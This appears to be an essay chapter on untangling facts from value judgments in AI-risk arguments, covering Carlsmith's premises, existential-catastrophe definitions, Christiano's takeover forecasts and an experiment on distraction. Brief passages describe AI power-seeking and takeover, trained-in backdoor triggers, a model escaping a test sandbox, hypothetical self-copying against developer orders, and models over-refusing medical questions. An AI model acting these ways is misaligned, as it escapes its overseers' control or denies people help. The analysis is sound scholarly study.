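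Reconstructing an argument too charitably credits the author with a better argument than the one they made, and filling in too many premises attributes the critic's opinions to the author. The right balance depends on the purpose. A reader who wants to say what the mathematicians believe should be charitable, mark every added premise as an addition, and ask the mathematicians if possible. A minister who has to act on the letter needs the complete version, because an overlooked side effect will do just as much damage whether or not anyone had a view about it.

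When an author's words fit two possible missing premises, it is better to write out both. For example, a campaigner might say only that AI companies must not gamble with our lives. The missing premise could be that the gamble is a bad one, or that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent. Better odds would answer only the first objection.

### Two conditions for building superintelligence

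The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence contains both kinds of objection. More than 850 public figures, including Hinton and Bengio, had signed it when Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* appeared. The signatories warn of economic displacement, loss of freedom and extinction. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* quotes it, and "strong public buy-in".

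Surveys could help establish whether either condition has been met. A consensus among scientists matters because it is evidence that superintelligence would be safe. Public support matters because of a value judgment that the signatories leave unstated, that nobody should impose so great a change on people who do not want it. It is not evidence of safety, since the public could be wrong.

We can separate the two conditions by imagining that scientists have shown beyond reasonable doubt that superintelligence would be safe, but most people still don't want it. Under the Statement, the ban would stay. A reader who objects to superintelligence only because it is dangerous has no reason to accept that result, and should support only the first condition. The ban would also stay if the public were enthusiastic but scientists were divided, so the signatories do not think public consent is enough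 to justify a risk that scientists consider unresolved.

Like the argument for a pause, this argument also needs the causal claim that a ban would not merely move the work to another country. The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so someone who signed the Statement could consistently oppose superintelligence even after both were met, for instance because it would give one company too much power.

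### Who has to prove what

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and one of the best-known accelerationists, demands extraordinary proof from people who want to restrict AI because it might destroy humanity. This is a claim about the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and what happens if it is inconclusive. The signatories of the Statement put the burden on the developers. As long as nobody can show whether superintelligence would be safe, developing it is legal under Andreessen's rule but not under theirs.

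Such a rule is partly a value judgment, for the reason Rudner gave. Criminal courts, for instance, require proof beyond reasonable doubt because most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

There is also a factual reason to demand strong evidence for some claims, which is that they were very unlikely to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise:

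**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose Ana and Ben both start by giving a danger one chance in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Ana will act once the probability reaches 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999/9, or 111. Ben will act at 50%, or even odds, so he needs a ratio of 999.

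| Probability before the evidence | Ratio needed to reach Ana's 10% | Ratio needed to reach Ben's 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 19 |

Ben always needs evidence nine times as strong as Ana does because his threshold is higher. The starting probability makes an even bigger difference. If a danger's starting probability is 5%, the evidence hardly has to be extraordinary to meet Ana's threshold.

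Andreessen's argument depends on an unstated empirical premise and an unstated value judgment. The empirical premise is that, before looking at any particular evidence, we should consider extinction from AI very unlikely. The value judgment is that restricting AI needlessly would be bad enough, compared with missing a real danger, to justify a high standard of proof. Both are debatable, and someone could accept either without the other. A person who thinks the danger very unlikely but considers a few months' delay almost harmless should ask for much less proof than Andreessen does.

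People who want developers to prove that their systems are safe also need to say how much doubt they would tolerate, and why, because nobody can prove with complete certainty that any technology is safe.

### AlgorithmWatch on long-term risk

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. They conclude that people should concentrate on governing existing AI systems. They think that talk of superintelligence receives too much attention, and that estimates of the probability of catastrophe seem more precise than they are. They do not dismiss long-term risks, and they agree that future people matter.

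The value judgments here are unusually easy to find, so readers can tell exactly which ones they disagree with. Loi and colleagues call their approach "rights-first, participatory, and evidence-led" and name justice and autonomy as their principles. They also argue that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

The difficulty is with the causal claim by Loi and colleagues that treating speculative disasters as calculable redirects attention and resources away from the harm that AI does today. As evidence of where resources go, they report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. This shows that the field is well funded, but not where the money would have gone otherwise. If the donors would have spent it on malaria, funding alignment took nothing away from people whom an algorithm wrongly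 refused a loan. The claim may still be true of politicians' time, which is limited. A study could test this by comparing what legislatures did about discrimination by algorithms before and after extinction became a popular topic. Loi and colleagues are more cautious about a related claim, that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes, such as the erosion of democracy. They say empirical research is needed to establish how common this bias is.

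### Longtermism where nobody needs it

Loi and colleagues aim much of their criticism at longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. They object that if we multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, no present concern can compete. They even see Andreessen's 2023 manifesto as sharing longtermism's focus on the future, but as more optimistic.

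This is a serious objection to anyone who argues that way. But critics often assume that everyone who worries about extinction argues that way, and many arguments for preventing extinction depend only on the value of the lives of people already alive. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* asks the world to treat the danger that AI will wipe out humanity as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. A person who gave no weight to future generations could sign that, because extinction would kill everyone alive.

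Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, counting only people now living. That is a thousandth of the world's population of just over eight billion, so the figure assumes that the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9.9%. If the risk fell by a thousandth of its current level, from 10% to 9.99%, the expected number would be about 800,000.

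We can test whether an argument depends on longtermism by leaving out future people and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The answer often depends on how large the proposal's drawbacks are. Suppose a law would delay new medicines and so cause 20 million deaths among people now alive. If the law cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, it would save about 80 million of them in expectation, and its supporters would not need to mention future generations. If it cut the risk by only 0.1 points, it would save about 8 million, and its supporters would need another premise. That premise might be longtermism, the view that we should give extra weight to the worst outcome, or the view that the end of every language, family and culture would be a loss beyond the deaths themselves.

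Two of AlgorithmWatch's other objections apply to Gowers's calculation even though it leaves out future people. First, nobody has observed many civilizations and counted how many AI destroyed, so any figure for the risk is a personal judgment rather than a measured frequency. Second, a calculation that adds up lives cannot account for a right that nobody may violate, no matter how many lives violating it would save.

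## Splitting terms that describe and judge at once

Premises are easy to label when each is either factual or evaluative, but some are both, such as the mathematicians' premise that AI will pose a serious risk of grave harm. Until someone separates the two parts, people who reject the judgment will seem to be denying the facts.

### Alexandrova's three rules

The term "mixed claim" comes from work on the science of well-being. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a hypothesis mixed if it meets two conditions:

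- It is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a statistical relationship.
- The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment, for instance about what is morally right or what is good for a person.

The claim "long commutes lower well-being" both describes and judges. Researchers can survey commuters to test it, but first they have to decide what well-being is. Some psychologists measure the balance of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, others ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and others look at how well people function. The choice depends partly on what the researcher thinks makes a life go well.

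This problem differs from the one Rudner raised, which was about the value judgment in deciding how much evidence to demand. Better data can reduce Rudner's problem, but even a complete record of every commuter's moods would not show that well-being consists of good moods.

Alexandrova sees two dangers in mixed claims. One is imposition, when researchers build in a view that the people they study have good reason to reject. For example, some economists have proposed measuring a nation's well-being by its citizens' emotions alone, though citizens may also care about trust, kindness or justice. The other is inattention, when researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgment. For example, a British Treasury economist once told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

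Her advice comes in three rules:

1. Say openly what value judgment the definition presupposes, and that there are alternatives.
2. Check whether the finding would hold under those alternatives. If it would, the disagreement about values doesn't matter here.
3. If it wouldn't, consult the people concerned, including those whom the research will affect.

The second rule can save a great deal of argument. Suppose testers send three AI models 1,000 requests for help with weapons and 1,000 ordinary medical questions:

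| | Gave help with weapons | Refused a medical question |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 200 |
| Model B | 20 | 50 |
| Model C | 4 | 40 |

Whether model A is safer than model B depends on whether "safe" covers only the harm a model does by answering, or also the harm it does by refusing to answer someone who is ill. Model C is safer than both under either definition. A hospital can therefore pick C without choosing a definition, but if C is too expensive, the hospital will have to choose one to judge whether A or B is safer.

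Alexandrova illustrates the third rule with the UK Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what a measure of national well-being should include. The resulting measure combined happiness and life satisfaction with factors such as life expectancy and education. Alexandrova admits that proper consultation is expensive and might not work. Consultation also can't prove that the chosen values are correct, though it gives people a reason to accept a measure they would not have chosen themselves.

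### Replacing the mixed term

A reader who finds a mixed term in an argument about AI can split it like this:

1. Replace the term with a description that people with opposing values could check in the same way.
2. State separately why the thing described is bad, good or permissible.
3. Put both statements back into the argument and see whether the conclusion still follows.

A neutral replacement for "AI chatbots manipulate voters" might be "People who discuss an election with a chatbot change their vote more often than people who read the same information in a leaflet." The value judgment might be "It is wrong to change people's votes in this way, even with true information." Many people who dislike manipulation would reject that judgment, because to them manipulation involves deceit. They would want a different description, such as "The chatbot changes votes by telling people false things."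 Readers can't tell from the original sentence which description its author meant, and the two call for different studies and different laws.

Alexandrova would not want scientists to remove every mixed claim in this way. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed that scientists should only estimate how far something meets a standard, which they can do without endorsing the standard, and not appraise it, which means endorsing a standard and judging by it. A psychologist would then say, "If well-being means functioning well over a whole life, then happiness can sometimes reduce it." Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose which theories of well-being to study, since no one can study them all. Leaving that choice to philosophers would waste what scientists know. For example, psychologists who have seen how institutions affect orphans have learned something about what is good for children.

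Uwe Peters objected in 2023 that choosing an "if" is just choosing a research topic, which every science has to do. Readers of a public argument do not need to settle this dispute, because they want to know which half of a sentence they disagree with, and Nagel's method works well for that. Alexandrova's warning still applies, because whoever writes the neutral replacement decides what to leave out, so it helps to ask the original speaker whether the replacement covers what they were worried about.

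### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), one of the best-known arguments about AI risk, already separates most of its facts from its values. It sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The probabilities are now out of date, but the structure is still useful.

| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
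|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how having power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
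| 4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth premise shows how to handle a mixed term. Carlsmith follows "high-impact", a vague term, with a figure of $1 trillion, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. People can check whether a disaster cost that much without agreeing on how terrible it was.

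The sixth premise evaluates the outcome that the fifth describes. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, divides the argument at the same point, listing "disempowerment" and "existential catastrophe" as separate claims. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the argument was right. By then people could observe whether humanity had lost power to AI, but if it had, they could still disagree about whether this was an existential catastrophe.

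Some facts bear on the sixth premise, such as what the AI systems would do with the world and whether they would be conscious. But a person who knew all these facts would still have to judge how much worse that future was than the one humanity lost, including whether AI successors could have value of their own. Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of 95% and remarked, "I haven't thought about this one very much."

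Suppose one reader accepts all six of his estimates, and another accepts the first five but gives the sixth only 50%. The first reader reports a 5.1% chance of existential catastrophe and the second reports 2.7%. Both put the chance that humanity permanently loses power at 5.4%, so they would have no reason to argue about the technology. A journalist might still mistakenly write that the second reader is only half as worried about AI getting out of control.

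Even the sixth premise leaves out part of what Carlsmith cares about. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, and he does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI, but he wants humanity to choose this deliberately rather than have it forced on us. That is a judgment about consent, not about how good the future would be. Someone who shared it might expect AI systems to create a wonderful future, give the sixth premise only 10%, and still think taking power from humanity was a terrible wrong. Their overall probability would be about 0.5%, which makes them look almost indifferent.

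In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The new total does not show which premises had changed. A higher estimate could come from faster progress in AI, less faith in companies' caution or a darker view of life under AI, and only the last could be a change in values. Publishing the figure for disempowerment beside the total would remove some of the doubt.

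### What makes a catastrophe "existential"

Carlsmith took his definition of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, and the sixth premise is evaluative because the definition is. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* puts Ord's wording next to two earlier ones by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk":

- Bostrom in 2002: an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".
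- Bostrom about a decade later: premature extinction, or the permanent and drastic destruction of life's "potential for desirable future development".
- Ord in 2020: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

The word "desirable" makes the value judgment obvious. "Potential" contains one too, since humanity also has the potential to torture people for a million years, and nobody would call losing that potential a catastrophe.

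Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that such definitions tie the study of catastrophe to one group's values. They trace the definitions to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism (aiming for the largest possible sum of well-being), longtermism, and transhumanism (the view that it would be good to explore ways of living beyond the human). Their best example comes from Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes, which includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". By that standard, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone, even though many people would be delighted with the first outcome.

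Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and the ethics of different kinds of society. They also want the public to have more say in which risks are worth taking. They point out that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favored consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. They acknowledge that an unpopular view can be right, but they worry about relying on a single unusual view when nobody knows which moral theory is correct.

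Defenders of the field can reasonably reply that people with unusual values may specialize in problems that others neglect, just as some charities work only for animals. They can also reply that giving less weight to future people, who cannot vote or answer surveys, is itself a controversial choice. These replies justify research that begins from Bostrom's values, but they don't answer the more important complaint, which is about giving the public a single probability of "existential catastrophe" without explaining what it includes.

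Could researchers avoid the problem by talking only about extinction? Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that even this takes some care. Humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does, so the concern has to be with premature extinction. If our descendants slowly evolved into another species, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anything bad having happened. More importantly, a definition limited to extinction leaves out some outcomes that worry researchers at least as much:

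- A nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns.
- An oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.
- Climate change permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

To include these, Greaves considers definitions based on how much of the future's value an event destroys. One version counts any event that causes the loss of "a large fraction" of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves says that "large" might reasonably mean 90% or 50%. Suppose a permanent world dictatorship would make the future worth 60% less. It would be an existential catastrophe under the 50% cutoff but not the 90% one, so two people could disagree about whether the term applies while agreeing about what the dictatorship would do and how bad it would be.

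Greaves also notes that some people do not think premature extinction would be enormously bad. They may think that failing to create future people harms nobody, give much more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness, or believe that humans do more harm to other animals than good to themselves. Those people could still dread a permanent dictatorship. If a report combines extinction and dictatorship into one probability, they can't tell from it how likely dictatorship is.

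### "Or similarly bad outcomes"

Combining the two has become common. In September 2026 the AI researcher Samuel Marks wrote of the potential for "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the phrase grimly funny and asked which outcomes are similarly bad. Some outcomes on Greaves's list might qualify, depending on what someone thinks is bad about extinction.

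If a war killed four billion people and civilization then recovered, someone who thinks extinction is bad because eight billion people would die could fairly call the war "similarly bad", since it would be about half as bad. Someone who mainly cares about the generations that would never be born would consider the war terrible but far less bad than extinction, because nearly all of those generations could still exist.

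Surveys of experts have the same problem when they ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Suppose three experts all expect the following, with no overlap between the outcomes:

| Outcome by 2100 | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 1% |
| People live in comfort, but can never again overrule the AI systems that govern them | 4% |
| People stay in charge, but permanently give up advanced technology | 10% |

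An expert who thinks only the first outcome is severe enough will answer 1%. One who also counts the loss of control will answer 5%. If the question were instead about "existential catastrophe", an expert who followed Bostrom's list might include the end of technological progress and answer 15%. A newspaper could report that experts are deeply divided over what AI will do, even though these three agree completely about that.

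A better survey would ask separately how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be compared with extinction. It would have to describe disempowerment in observable terms, such as whether any human group could still shut down the AI systems that run its government. Longer surveys tire people out, and the combined question is useful for finding out whether experts are worried at all, but its answer should never appear under the headline "Chance of human extinction".

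Benthall's formula for risk can help keep description and judgment separate. It multiplies the hazard by the exposure, meaning the value of what is at risk, and by how vulnerable that is to the hazard. Two people who expect the same events may therefore disagree about how large a risk is because they value different things. Benthall points out that Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI dominating humanity involve a different exposure from warnings about AI helping someone build a deadly virus. Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the top intelligence should ask a chicken. There are billions of chickens, so he was warning about losing control over our lives rather than dying out, and evidence about viruses will neither support nor refute that warning.

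### "Aligned" with what?

Mixed terms also appear in technical research that looks purely empirical. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend. In a common method, people rank a model's answers by how helpful, harmless and honest they are, and developers train the model to produce answers that would rank highly. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, argues that this field is "strongly value-laden", meaning that values affect it more than they affect most sciences, because its results are uncertain but influence important decisions, such as whether to release a model, and because many of its central claims are mixed.

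One of Dung's examples is a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who reported that they could train a model in skills such as coding "without any degradation in alignment or performance". The part about alignment splits into two statements:

- The training did not make the model's answers do worse by the standards of the crowdworkers who had ranked such answers.
- Those crowdworkers' rankings are a good guide to how a model ought to behave.

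A model's improved ratings are a finding, but the model may not have become more helpful. Dung suggests that long, careful answers might help people more than they realize, because such answers take effort to read. If so, a model could become less helpful while its ratings improved.

As evidence that researchers leave the second kind of statement unsaid, Dung cites the abstracts of the empirical studies he used to introduce the field. No abstract labelled an assumption as ethical or normative, or included a statement that the conclusions depended on one. This is weak evidence about the whole field, because he chose fewer than ten studies, and he says that only a comprehensive review could show how common the practice is. Abstracts are also short, and Bai and colleagues did discuss the issue in the body of their paper. They wrote that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help to decide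 how a model should behave, but they considered crowdworkers' judgments good enough for exploring "technical alignment".

Technical alignment research can study how to make a system pursue a given goal and leave the choice of goal to others, just as an engineer can study how to make a missile hit its target without deciding what the target should be. Dung accepts that researchers could present their results in this way, but argues that they usually don't. He thinks researchers who define "harmless" by user ratings should do more than state the definition somewhere in the paper. They should identify it as an ethical assumption, present their main results as depending on it, and mention that reasonable people might choose differently.

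The reply works better for some studies than for others. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly when a prompt contained a certain trigger, and found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove the behavior. A reader who saw nothing wrong with the behavior could still accept that finding, because it concerns whether training removed something the researchers had put there. Ministers and customers are more likely to hear the claim "This model is aligned," which is much harder to accept without sharing the researchers' values.

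Dung recommends that researchers state their most controversial value assumptions and have outsiders examine them, for example through panels of citizens who hear from experts and then deliberate. He does not want public opinion to dictate the research, partly because people in a free society may work on a problem for ethical reasons that most others don't share.

### "Artificial general intelligence"

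Forecasts about AI often depend on a technical-sounding term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that AGI is a thick concept, like the ones Putnam discussed. Calling behavior intelligent partly expresses approval of it, and anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth matching.

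Definitions of AGI and proposed tests for AI vary in which tasks they count. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work such as raising one's own children. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Another group of researchers excluded physical tasks.

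Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that no definition of AGI can escape political, social and ethical priorities. Those priorities affect the choice of a definition more than its application. Economists can measure what employers pay for a task without believing that pay shows what matters. Nagel described this difference between estimating and appraising. A forecast based on OpenAI's definition can therefore be a good empirical premise, as long as the forecaster gives the definition and says how to measure it.

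The choice of definition causes trouble when an argument uses the forecast to support a recommendation. Suppose a campaigner says that AGI will arrive in 2030 and that governments must protect workers before then. An AI system that could do every office job but not make coffee in a stranger's kitchen might meet OpenAI's definition and fail Wozniak's test. A forecast based on OpenAI's definition would be the more useful warning for an accountant. A home care worker needs to know when a machine will be able to lift a patient out of bed, and may not learn that from a date for AGI.

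## Making the empirical part testable

Once a term such as AGI has a definition that people can check, we then need to ask what evidence could settle a claim that uses it. Some claims can be tested right away, but others will be settled too late for the answer to be useful.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models from human feedback, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview from 16 November, Christiano argues, as a private citizen, that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from thieves. The premises behind this view need very different kinds of evidence:

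| What could settle it | Premise | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement now | Outsiders with little skill can get at AI companies' internal code | Hire security testers to try |
| An experiment | Better grading of AI models' work makes the next few generations easier to control | Train two versions of a model, one with the better grading, and compare them |
| A dated forecast | AI could become superintelligent within a year | Look again in November 2027 |
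| Nothing before the decision | The companies would probably lose control of a superintelligence | Build one |

Sorting the premises shows which arguments are worth having now. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who doubts that the companies are this exposed can ask for a security test, and the result will be useful whatever happens with superintelligence.

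In the 1972 essay "Science and Trans-Science", the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called questions like the one in the last row trans-scientific, meaning that people can put them to science but science cannot answer them. One of his examples was whether a very low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. That is a question of fact, but Weinberg reported that a direct experiment would take about 8 billion mice. To measure the chance of a very rare reactor accident, engineers might have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where science ends and trans-science begins.

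A trans-scientific question can still be a question of fact. Whether people could control a superintelligence has a factual answer, and hoping that they could doesn't make it more likely to be true. But a government that has to act before anyone knows the answer must make a value judgment, much as Rudner described.

### Turning a warning into a forecast

A vague prediction becomes a forecast that people can check once it has four parts:

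1. **Event.** Say what would have to happen, in terms that both sides could observe.
2. **Date.** Say when the forecast ends.
3. **Threshold.** Say how much of the event is enough to count.
4. **Source.** Say who or what will decide whether it happened.

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the definition of a takeover that followed: AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

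That definition supplies most of a checkable event, which might be that a government orders some AI systems to shut down, tries to enforce the order, and fails. The lectures began on 9 November, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, so the forecast ends on 9 November 2029. The threshold might be that the systems keep running for 30 days after the order. The source could be a panel that Christiano and a critic choose together in advance.

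Choosing a source is the hardest part, because a takeover might leave nobody free to report it. AI systems could also be in charge without any government having tested whether it could stop them. The checkable event is therefore narrower than the one Christiano gave a probability for, and it would be wrong to apply his probability to it without asking him.

The word "high" also needs a number. Christiano said it was hard to give one, but that the risk over three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later, he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions. These estimates are consistent, since a constant yearly risk of about 21% compounds to roughly 50% over three years (0.79³ ≈ 0.5).

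Christiano's coin-flip forecast is also conditional on AI being developed "as fast as possible." If governments slow AI down in 2027 and nothing goes wrong by 2029, that won't show the forecast was wrong, because its condition wasn't met. "As fast as possible" would need its own threshold, such as a minimum growth rate in the computing power that companies use for training.

Writing the forecast out also guards against exaggeration. According to Wells's subtitle, Christiano says that AI "will probably kill most of us". In the passages Wells quotes, Christiano said that many people would be reasonably likely to die in a takeover, and that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause of death can still have a probability below 50%. If someone has a 30% chance of dying in an AI accident, 25% from heart disease and 45% from something else,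 AI could be the leading cause even though the person will probably die some other way.

The finished question should also be clear enough that reasonable people couldn't still argue about the answer afterwards. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for this, with grades from "bad" to "great". A question about whether AI will "get out of control" by 2029 would surely receive the lowest grade.

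### When a checkable forecast tells us little

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and no takeover happens. The first gave that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99%, so the likelihood ratio is 90/99, or about 0.91. By Bayes' rule, an observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the first a 48% chance instead of 50%, so a year without a takeover is only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

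Forecasts about less extreme events let us see sooner whose predictions are more accurate. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about whether AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and can control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's predictions are easier to check, because we can time a robot folding laundry. But even if the laundry prediction came true, we would learn little about whether a superintelligence would obey us. It would help more to forecast an early event that bears on the catastrophe itself.

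### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to find such events. Researchers ask experts which earlier developments would most change their minds about a distant outcome. Each development becomes a fork in the tree, and forecasters estimate how likely it is and how likely the distant outcome would be with and without it.

Take a forecaster who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. The sign might be that, by the end of 2028, an AI system copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there for a week against its developer's orders. The forecaster thinks the sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, the estimate will rise to 30%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 5%. To check that these numbers are consistent, weight each new estimate by its probability and add them up:

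**0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 6% + 4% = 10%**

The total matches today's estimate, as it should. If seeing the sign would raise the estimate, not seeing it has to lower the estimate at least a little. A forecaster who said 30% with the sign but still 10% without it would get a total of 14%, and would have to change at least one number.

The sign is also informative. Out of 100 possible futures, it appears in 20, and 6 of those end in catastrophe. Of the other 80, 4 end in catastrophe. So the sign appears in 6 of the 10 catastrophic futures (60%) but 14 of the 90 others (16%). It is nearly four times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not.

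Now add a skeptic who puts the risk at 1%:

| | Worried forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sign appears | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it appears | 30% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does not | 5% | 0.6% |
| Risk today | 10% | 1% |

Today one forecaster's estimate is ten times the other's. That ratio will fall to one and a half if the sign appears, but only to about eight if it doesn't, so the two forecasters mostly disagree about whether AI systems will ever do such a thing. Some groups of skeptics and worried experts have spent months looking for questions of this kind.

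A sign can be informative without being useful. Suppose Ana and Ben share the worried forecaster's numbers. Under the threshold rule, Ana acts at 10% and Ben at 50%. Ana is undecided today, and the sign would settle whether she acts. Ben won't act whether his estimate ends up at 30% or 5%, so he has no practical reason to wait for the sign or pay for research into it.

The wording of a prediction has to be settled before the event. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, describes how an OpenAI model that was supposed to stay in a sealed test environment reached the data platform Hugging Face. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to this incident. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking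 and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Each could count the incident as support for their own view. If they had agreed beforehand on "an AI system escapes from a test environment with its normal safeguards switched on", both would have known in advance that an incident like this one would not count.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A complaint full of value judgments may still contain a testable claim. Many critics share AlgorithmWatch's concern that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that line. Ball renewed the complaint in September 2026. He wants urgent laws against dangers such as fraud and deepfakes, and cites the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's point that claims about extinction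 may create a smokescreen for the real dangers, intentionally or not.

The complaint combines a causal claim, that talk of extinction reduces attention to present harms, with a value judgment, that present harms deserve the attention more. People can test the causal claim without agreeing on the judgment.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had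 rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

Reading about existential threats made people more likely to think AI capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If those headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Mostly they didn't:

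| Change in ratings of immediate harms after existential-risk headlines | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for the number of tests, the drop had a P value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. That makes a real drop doubtful but doesn't rule it out. By Rudner's reasoning, someone who thinks distraction would be a serious harm has reason to want another experiment. Hoes and Gilardi's title is unqualified,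 but in their results they write more carefully that they did not find "consistent evidence" of distraction.

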